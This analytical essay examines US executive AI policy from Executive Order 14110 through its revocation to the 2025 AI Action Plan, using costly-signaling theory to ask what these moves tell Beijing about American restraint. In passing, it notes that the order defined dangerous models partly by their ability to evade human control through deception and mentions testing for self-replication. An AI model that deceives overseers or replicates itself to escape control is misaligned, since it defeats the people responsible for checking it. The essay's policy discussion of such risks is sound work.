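# US executive AI policy from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan: what its reversals tell Beijing about American restraint

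## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, in October 2023. Among many other things, it required companies developing the largest AI models to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Congress did not vote on the order, its revocation or the plan.

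The sequence of US policy changes matters to other governments, especially China's. Chinese leaders can consider holding back if they expect Washington to do so at some point, but slowing down looks like surrender if they expect it to press on regardless. Restraint here means a government's choice not to develop or deploy an AI capability, or to do so more slowly than it could. A signal is any act or statement from which another government draws conclusions about intentions. Because Beijing cannot see American intentions directly, it has to infer them from orders, revocations, speeches and budgets.

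Suppose Chinese officials are trying to tell whether the US government would hold back on some dangerous capability if China did the same, or wants a lead whatever China does. Either kind of government could publish the same promise of caution. The one that wants a lead may even be more eager to do so, because the race becomes easier to win if China believes the promise and slows down.

How much an observer should learn from such a promise depends on a single comparison, the likelihood ratio:

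likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the government is restrained) ÷ P(evidence, if the government is racing)

Here P stands for probability. A ratio of 1 means that both governments were equally likely to produce the evidence, so the observer has learned nothing. A ratio above 1 favours restraint, and a ratio below 1 favours racing. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning, so its ratio is close to 1. A costly signal is an act that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating, which raises the ratio. The size of the loss doesn't matter in itself, because an act that both governments would be equally willing to take has a ratio of 1 however much they lose by it.

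The political scientist Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can be informative even when it is cheap talk, if making it risks a breach in the wider relationship, because a state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk. This argument applies poorly to reassurance. A promise of caution offends nobody in Beijing, so a government racing to develop AI has no comparable reason to avoid making one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) treat private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk, but allow that officials who stress the same aims consistently over time may shift a rival's beliefs a little.

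### Tying hands and sinking costs

The theory of costly signals developed around threats of war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the credibility of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. Moscow had reason to doubt an American threat to fight a nuclear war on an ally's behalf, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer was for leaders to make backing down impossible or ruinous, so that the other side would no longer have to guess at their resolve.

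James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal credible. A leader ties hands by creating a cost that applies only if they later break a commitment. The usual example is a public pledge, because voters punish a leader who backs down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A leader sinks costs by incurring them immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as when a state mobilises troops. Tying hands changes the leader's later incentives, while sinking costs shows only that the leader cared enough to incur them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the distinction between commitment and signaling, which scholars had often confused before Fearon.

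Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples of tying hands include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models, which a government or company would break with some damage to its reputation. Their examples of sinking costs include large-scale investment in testing facilities, because the money is gone whether or not anyone later keeps a promise.

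In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never incur or create the costs and then fail to act. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon added that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case, and he left this as a puzzle.

Patell and Guest apply this theory, which concerns states trying to look tough, to how the United States could look restrained. Here the word has a narrower meaning than above, a believable promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. On their analysis, sunk costs are a weak signal because a government that intends to exploit a decisive advantage gains even more than a benign one from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime, so it will send the same signal and wait. Tied hands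 work somewhat better, but they need an audience willing to punish a broken promise. It is unclear whether American voters would turn on a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the breach appeared to benefit the United States. Foreign governments punish through repeated dealings, and a state that has outgrown its rivals may stop caring about those.

Their hardest case is an extreme one, in which deceit would bring near-total dominance. They expect reassurance to become easier once rivals doubt that such dominance is possible, or that Washington would want to use it. With a smaller promise, such as delaying one class of models for a year, there is less to gain from cheating, and ordinary political consequences matter more.

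Reiter makes a more basic objection, that states avoid tying their hands. Looking mainly at Cold War crises, he argues that leaders prefer flexible commitments because they don't want a promise to drag them into the wrong war. A president promising restraint on AI would worry instead about having to stand still while China moved ahead, but would have the same motive for leaving a way out. If Reiter is right, a foreign observer should expect American promises of restraint to include ways out, and should check how easy they are to use.

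### Two more kinds of cost

Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two properties gives four types of signal, of which scholars had named only two.

Installment costs are fixed future costs that the sender bears whatever it does. Quek's example is a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it each year adds installment costs. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of their value by keeping its word. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but make war less costly for a state that later fights one.

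Quek tested all four in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a fictional Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | Credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
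|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms a low cost bought no credibility at all; the scores at cost 2 are slightly below those at cost 0, though not by a statistically significant margin. Fearon had conjectured as much: a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was not prepared to make the full one. Only reducible costs improved credibility at every step. Installment costs were the weakest, and even the high-cost version did not significantly beat the free one. (The columns are better left uncompared from row to row. The free threat scored 4.45 in one experiment and 3.11 in another, so the wording evidently moved people.)

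The participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat from an invented country, and Chinese officials judging an American promise may respond differently. However, Quek cites Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018), who found that an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. The lesson about half-measures seems worth applying to Beijing, at least as a hypothesis.

Each new mechanism has a weakness when applied to AI. CSET's examples of installment costs are sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres. But Quek warns that a sender may stop paying installments, in which case the installments need to be backed by tied hands. A monitoring programme that runs on yearly budgets clearly has this problem. For reducible costs, Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which the United States could house a large number of AI chips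 in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word. They concede that this is far outside normal policy.

### What CSET's scheme leaves open

*Decoding Intentions* is the fullest attempt among these works to sort actual AI policies by signaling mechanism, though it is loose in places. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, since the sender bears sunk costs whether or not it backs down. The brief also lists licensing and registration requirements for algorithms under sunk costs. But a government can repeal those requirements, and then only the money already spent on complying is sunk, much of it by companies.

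It is harder to tell whether a racing government would have spent the money too. Such a government also wants models that work, and would build testing facilities for that reason alone. Patell and Guest similarly argue that spending on research into getting models to follow their written specifications shows little about restraint unless a public promise accompanies it, because developers and governments want the results anyway. By that reasoning, many safety policies have a likelihood ratio near 1, however worthwhile they may be on other grounds.

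Imbrie, Daniels and Toner find other limits in three cases: military AI and autonomy, "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. The same signal can affect different audiences differently. American statements that tie AI to human rights and privacy clearly express a commitment to those values, but they risk alienating partners who do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies lead much of the innovation, and their interests may differ from those of their home government, so messages from companies and the government can contradict each other. CSET's one-page summary, *Decoding Intentions*, adds that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recommend fitting signals into a coherent strategy and rehearsing them in tabletop exercises and dialogues with allies and competitors. Daniels's December 2023 op-ed in the *Bulletin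 of the Atomic Scientists*, *Costly signaling*, discussed Biden's order and the value of clear signals in AI policy.

### Evidence nobody meant to send

Governments also reveal things about themselves without trying to, an idea the political scientist Robert Jervis developed into a theory in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Jack Snyder recounts in *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis separated signals of intention, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are hard to fake because doing so would require too great a sacrifice or because they are too integral to the actor's make-up. A speech about responsible AI is a signal. The rate at which a country builds data centres is closer to an index, because a government that wanted a lead in AI could hardly stop building them just to appear restrained.

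Snyder treats Jervis's distinction between signals and indices as the forerunner of the one between cheap talk and costly signals. The two distinctions are close but not identical. A costly signal can be deliberate, as when a leader orders an expensive mobilisation to impress a rival, whereas an index need not have an intended audience. Domestic decisions are often indices. When a president cancels a predecessor's policy to please supporters at home, a foreign observer may trust the evidence more because it was not meant for foreigners.

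Jervis also found that people tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how much a rival intends the harm it causes and underestimate how much it is reacting to their own actions. Any likelihood ratio is therefore a subjective estimate, and two honest analysts can assign different ratios to the same event.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) sets out conditions under which rivals who begin with such suspicions can come to trust each other. In models of this kind, a trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, and an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. Neither state knows which kind it faces. One of them can make a gesture that would hurt it if the other took advantage, such as reducing its arsenal. A state with expansionist plans would find the reduction harder to bear than a state that only wants security, so the gesture distinguishes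 the two, and larger bargains can follow. Kydd's central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev's policy toward the West at the end of the Cold War.

A gesture of restraint must be large enough that a government still racing would not copy it, but small enough that a sincere government would dare to make it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether such a gesture is always possible. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, while others argue that benign states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed but is still safe to send. In AI, the strength of the signal also depends on the size of the sender's lead. A short pause by a country far ahead would prove rather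 little, because it would carry little risk and a racing government in the same position could also pause, hoping that its rival would stop for longer.

### Intention, ability and duration

If a president promises restraint at some sacrifice and Beijing concludes that the promise is sincere, Beijing has learned what the president intends now, but it still needs to know whether the president can carry the promise out. Private companies build the frontier models (the most capable of their time), so a president with no legal power to slow those companies is making a promise on their behalf.

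A signal's credibility also depends on how long the promise will last. In signaling models, each state usually has a fixed "type", meaning a set of aims that rivals cannot observe directly. But a state's aims can change, because officials leave, their successors want other things, and those who stay change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. For this reason alone, a signal that would be entirely convincing from a state with fixed aims may fail. A commitment can also last even if the president never wanted it, since Congress can pass a law over a veto and that law may outlast several presidents.

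Duration depends in part on legal form, and the main American instruments differ in who can end them:

- Executive order: a president signs it alone, and the same president or any successor can revoke it by signing another.
- Presidential memorandum: a less formal directive to federal agencies, which any president can likewise withdraw.
- Statute: Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto; repeal takes another statute.
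- Executive agreement: a pact with a foreign government that skips the Senate's treaty vote; if it rests on the president's authority alone, a successor can leave it alone.
- Treaty: it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, yet presidents have withdrawn from treaties without going back to the Senate, and the Constitution is silent on who may do so.

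## What did Executive Order 14110 restrain, and what did its revocation undo?

How much the revocation of Executive Order 14110 reveals depends on how much the order restrained American companies. If it had been holding them back, revoking it let them go faster, and Beijing would have good reason to revise its view of Washington. If it had mostly made them describe what they were already doing, its revocation gives Beijing less reason to do so.

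Most of the order has little to do with rivalry between states. Its 36 pages in the *Federal Register* cover subjects including workers' rights, discrimination, privacy, immigration and federal agencies' own use of AI. The rules for the most capable models are in section 4.2, which takes up about two of those pages.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 rests mainly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Presidents had stretched it before. The journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* (Understanding AI) that Trump used it in 2020 to make companies produce masks and ventilators, and Biden later used it to speed up baby formula production.

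Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, work in many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards still counted, so a company could not escape the definition by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

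Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- training runs, both under way and planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), including who owned them, who held them and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and whatever the company had done in response.

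Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything on it.

The order required companies to hand over test results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on testing, they had to report only the results of any tests they had chosen to run on a few dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. A company that had tested for none of these would apparently have had nothing to report. The text is less demanding than Lee's reading, in which the order made red-team tests compulsory for models well beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Whether the later guidance would have turned reporting into a duty to test is open to argument.

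### Where the thresholds lay

Biden left it to Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds until it did. These counted operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model had to be reported if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold.

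The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. At full theoretical speed, a cluster exactly on the line would bring a model to the line in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower than this. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, assume 30 to 50 percent of theoretical speed when they estimate costs, which would stretch the run to between 23 and 39 days. So a company with a reportable cluster could have trained a reportable model in little more than a month at most. At full speed, the same cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes, so developers with far smaller machines could cross it.

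No general-purpose model known in late 2023 seems to have crossed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. It puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, or half the threshold, and Inflection-2 at a tenth. Epoch rates its GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra estimates as low-precision, and a twofold error would put Gemini Ultra at the threshold. All three models would have reached the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10^25, which is a tenth of the American one.

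By contrast, one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research trained it in the first half of 2023 on 768 Nvidia chips, and they had no evident duty to report to Washington. Commerce later drafted a permanent rule that applied to "U.S. persons", a category that includes American companies and anyone located in the United States. Epoch AI also pointed out that a developer could include every known protein sequence in a large language model's training data without triggering the lower biological threshold, so long as most of the data was something else.

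The order was evidently meant for the next generation of models. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues expected the largest models to pass the order's threshold of 10^26 operations that year if training computation kept growing fourfold annually. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) records Grok-3 as the first model in Epoch's data to pass it. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

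Companies could still have had training to report while the order was in force, because the duty covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold would need 53 days at full speed to perform that many, so xAI must have started training well before the revocation unless its cluster was far larger. The order was revoked just as its main threshold was about to matter. Epoch projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

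### Foreign customers of American clouds

One part of section 4.2 did concern foreigners directly. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large AI model that could help in malicious cyber activity, and to identify that person. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify their customers' identities, and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

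Biden based these provisions on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce published a draft rule on 29 January 2024, according to the National Law Review.

This provision would have let Washington monitor Chinese companies that rented American computers, in keeping with the export controls that already limited which chips they could buy. Officials in Beijing would hardly count that as American restraint. The provision appeared in the same two pages as the disclosure requirements for American developers, and there is no reason to expect Chinese officials to have read one without the other.

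### What the government carried out

Commerce met its first deadline two days early, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The White House announced in a fact sheet that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information" (quoted in the law firm Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024).

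By the order's first anniversary, the companies had reported to Commerce the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The White House also claimed there that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. The fact sheet came out six days before a presidential election and is naturally flattering, but readers can check much of what it lists because agencies published the documents.

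Many of the hundred actions were documents: guidance for schools and landlords, risk frameworks from NIST, a report on AI and the power grid. A few had more force. From 2025, agencies were to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new framework, which encourages them to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, that set binding rules for how agencies use and buy AI. The Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute began testing major models before their release, but it did so under agreements with two leading developers and had no power to require it.

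Commerce got only one round of answers from the survey, but Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis". To collect them, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have required companies over the thresholds to notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs and new clusters, including any planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from the bureau. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

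The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre. The bureau guessed that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

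The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. It appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The regular reporting that Biden ordered in 2023 therefore seems never to have advanced beyond one survey and a proposed rule.

### Was any of this restraint?

Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government, but it did not make them stop or slow down. It did not cap training runs, block releases or require licences, and developers did not have to wait for an official to read their reports before continuing. A company could have told Commerce that its next model was alarmingly good at finding software vulnerabilities and released it the next morning without breaching the order.

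Biden did not present the order as a way to slow AI down, either. He wrote in its opening section that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and one of its eight principles was to ensure that "the companies and technologies of the future are made in America". He wanted testing to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits". In his last week in office he signed another order, on building data centres for AI, which refers to competitors who "are racing to take the lead" (Federal Register, 2025).

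The 2023 order described leadership in AI as more than being first. Biden wrote that leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that it included building safeguards and promoting them abroad. He committed to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", which must have been meant to include China. The United States acted on this in March 2024 by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and China was among the more than 100 countries that co-sponsored it. But such resolutions don't bind any country, so China could join without giving anything up.

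The order was arguably still a first step. A government cannot slow down a training run it doesn't know about. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit such runs, each would need to know where the large clusters were and what they could do, and section 4.2 required American owners to disclose this information. The government could also tighten the rules later. Lee made a similar argument the day after Biden signed the order. He expected it to have little short-term impact, partly because the companies most likely to train such large models had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models. But he thought extending the rules to more models would be relatively easy once a legal framework existed and the courts had upheld it.

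A government trying to win a race would want the same information, which weakens this case. Commerce gave such reasons for its proposed rule. It argued that American defence companies would have to build dual-use foundation models into their products "to remain internationally competitive", and that officials needed the reports to judge "whether action is necessary to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), likewise presents the rule as a way to assess capabilities relevant to defence. Washington might therefore have read the reports and concluded that it should speed companies up.

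Perhaps one shouldn't make too much of that wording, because the Defense Production Act exists to keep American industry ready to support national defence, and lawyers at Commerce had to justify the rule in those terms whatever their superiors hoped to achieve. The same document also discusses accidents, the theft of models and dangerous capabilities at length. The provision that Commerce cited lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, but not stop a company from training a model. Restraining companies would have required some other authority, and probably an act of Congress.

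An observer also couldn't count on the order becoming stricter if left alone. Commerce expected it to cover more companies as the technology advanced, but noted that updating the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". Such updates could raise the thresholds as models grew, which is sensible if the aim is to watch only the most advanced models.

The burden was small too. Commerce estimated that the proposed rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year from all new respondents combined. That is two or three full-time employees, spread across companies that were spending tens of millions of dollars or more on a single training run. CSET counts registration requirements as sunk costs, but this one was very small, and Quek's experiments give reason to doubt that it would add any credibility.

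This suggests a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. A government that cared only about winning would also have found most of what companies reported useful. It might have been less likely to ask about self-replication, or to define dangerous models partly by their ability to evade human control. Those parts of the order are some evidence that the people who wrote it took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Because they wrote mainly for American companies and agencies, with Beijing at most a secondary audience, this evidence is less suspect than a diplomatic assurance would be.

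We cannot tell from the order how far the Biden administration would have gone with more legal authority. Lee pointed out that Congress was nowhere near passing a law on AI, and that the courts might yet decide that even the reporting duty exceeded the president's authority. A president who wanted only to monitor companies might have written section 4.2, but so might one who wanted to restrain them and had no statute that allowed it.

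### The revocation

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. When Trump did so, *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described him as having kept a campaign promise. Any foreign government following the election therefore had six months' notice that the reporting duty might end on the first day of a new presidency, and would have learned more from the election result than from the revocation.

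On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once. Executive Order 14110, on AI, is the 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions relating to the West Bank. In the opening section Trump gives reasons that concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but he does not mention AI.

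On its own, Executive Order 14148 is poor evidence of American intentions for AI. Trump used it to revoke his predecessor's actions in bulk, and he might have included the AI order even if he had no view about the technology. The platform is better evidence because it singled out the AI order. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, is better still because it deals only with AI.

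In that order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described some existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That complaint has more to do with Biden's equity provisions than with reports about training runs. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan that became *Winning the Race*.

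The first section of Executive Order 14179 states that it revokes certain AI policies, but Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 three days earlier, and the later order doesn't revoke anything else by name. Its practical effect comes from section 5, because revoking an order doesn't automatically undo the guidance, rules and memoranda that agencies have issued under it. In that section, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where this would take time, they were to grant every available exemption until they had finished. Trump set a 60-day deadline for the two OMB memoranda on federal use of AI.

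Trump's revocation left in place the national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in Executive Order 13694. Biden had used the AI order to amend Obama's order, so Trump had to report the revocation to Congress. On 17 March 2025 he did so in a letter to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and wrote that the emergency "remains in effect". Congress printed the letter as House Document 119-28.

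### What ended and what survived

Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers. This is true of Biden's instructions, but much of what they relied on predated his order or had a separate basis.

| Element | Legal basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
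| Instruction to collect reports on models and clusters | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Interim thresholds of 10^26, 10^23 and 10^20 a second | Executive Order 14110 | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Instruction to write rules on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 14110, using emergency economic powers | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Commerce proposal citing the Defense Production Act and Executive Orders 13603 and 14110 | No final version appeared |
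| Rules for agencies' own AI | OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |
| Finished guidance and reports | Various agencies | Stayed unless an agency withdrew or replaced them |
| National emergency over cyberattacks | Executive Order 13694 and emergency statutes | Remained in effect |
| Earlier order on cloud services and cyberattacks | Executive Order 13984 | Not among the 78 revocations |
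| Commerce's authority to survey industry | Executive Order 13603 | Not among the 78 revocations |
| President's power to demand information from companies | Defense Production Act | Unaffected, because only Congress can repeal it |

Most of the hundred actions that the Biden White House had counted were finished guidance and reports. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP that completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies worked to replace it. That was weak protection, because three days after revoking the order Trump told agencies to look for work to replace. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

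The revocation also could not erase what officials had already learned. In the 2024 survey, companies had told Commerce about their tests, plans and clusters. But this information goes out of date quickly. At the fourfold annual growth that Rahman and colleagues report, the largest training runs of January 2026 would be 16 times the size of those in January 2024.

The cloud provisions had a longer history than the reporting duty. Biden built them on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and which he unsurprisingly left standing. The part of section 4.2 directed at foreigners thus had the firmest support in both parties. A Chinese analyst comparing the two presidents could reasonably conclude that they differed more about requiring information from American companies than about monitoring foreign ones. Trump's 78 revocations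 also left out the data-centre order that Biden had signed a week earlier.

Of what survived the revocation, the Defense Production Act matters most for the question of restraint. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its rule in 2024, it cited a power that Congress had given the president and that the president had delegated to Commerce in Executive Order 13603, long before Executive Order 14110. The bureau routinely uses this power to survey industries that matter to national defence. Trump withdrew the instruction to use it on AI developers, and his policy of dominance gave officials little encouragement to do so on their own. But as long as Congress keeps the Act in force and the delegation stands, a president who wants the reports back can ask Commerce to conduct another survey.

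## What does the "win the race" language of the AI Action Plan tell a rival?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the words "Winning the Race" on 23 July, six months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Its main text opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On an earlier page, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

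A Chinese official who read only the "win the race" language would conclude that Washington had no intention of slowing down. Most of the rest of the plan supports that conclusion. But the White House also kept a good deal of safety work going, and it wrote the plan mainly for Americans.

### Thirty sections and three orders

Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, signing as national security adviser. The plan's three "pillars" are innovation, infrastructure (data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them), and international diplomacy and security. They contain 30 short sections, each listing actions for federal agencies.

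*The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, a set of comments by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number of actions in the plan at more than 90. A count of the bullet points gives 103, one of which appears twice. Many of the actions have nothing to do with rivalry, such as guidance on the tax treatment of AI courses and a proposal to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land.

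The plan isn't law, and it is weaker than an executive order because it only makes recommendations. Dean Ball, who helped draft it, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post published the same day, that it listed steps agencies could take over one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. Michael Horowitz, one of the Council's contributors, warned that many of the steps might never happen because the White House had not specified funding for them. Congress has shown interest, though. A subcommittee called Kratsios as a witness in January 2026 to help it prepare legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

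Trump gave parts of the plan more force by signing three executive orders on the day it came out:

- In Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told agencies to ease environmental reviews, offer federal land and find financial support for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power plants, chips and cables behind them.
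- In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), he told agencies to buy only language models whose developers had built them to be truthful and ideologically neutral.
- In Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Commerce Department to choose groups of companies that would sell complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad, with federal financing.

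Trump also used the first of these to revoke the data-centre order that Biden had signed in January, which he had left out of his 78 earlier revocations. Both presidents wanted more data centres built in the United States, so this reversal is weak evidence that US policy changed direction.

### Promises of speed

Much of the innovation pillar concerns rules that the administration thinks slow companies down. The White House asked its budget office to work with every agency on revising or repealing anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI. It also proposed reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for any that burdened innovation. For infrastructure, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio offered the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" Companies were already planning to build. Earlier that month, Trump had announced over $90 billion of AI and energy investment in Pennsylvania, according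 to the White House's *President Trump Solidifies U.S. Position as Leader in AI* (2025).

The AI Action Plan lists Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked, among the red tape already removed. The introduction calls Biden's actions "dangerous", but two pages later the plan describes the order more carefully, as one that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is accurate, because the order set no limits on training or release. By the White House's own account, then, the order Trump revoked was closer to a prospect of restraint than to actual restraint.

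A president can't revoke state laws, so the White House recommended that agencies with AI-related funds consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* points out that Congress had recently rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The administration was therefore using federal money to pursue a goal that Congress had refused.

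Of the plan's promises of speed, the one about state laws may be the most informative to a foreign observer. With no federal statute on frontier models in sight, state laws were among the few American rules that could slow a developer and also survive a change of president. A government that wanted to keep the option of restraint would have some reason to leave them alone, though it might equally prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. The plan did not propose a national rule. It did promise not to interfere with "prudent laws" that were "not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it did not specify which laws those were.

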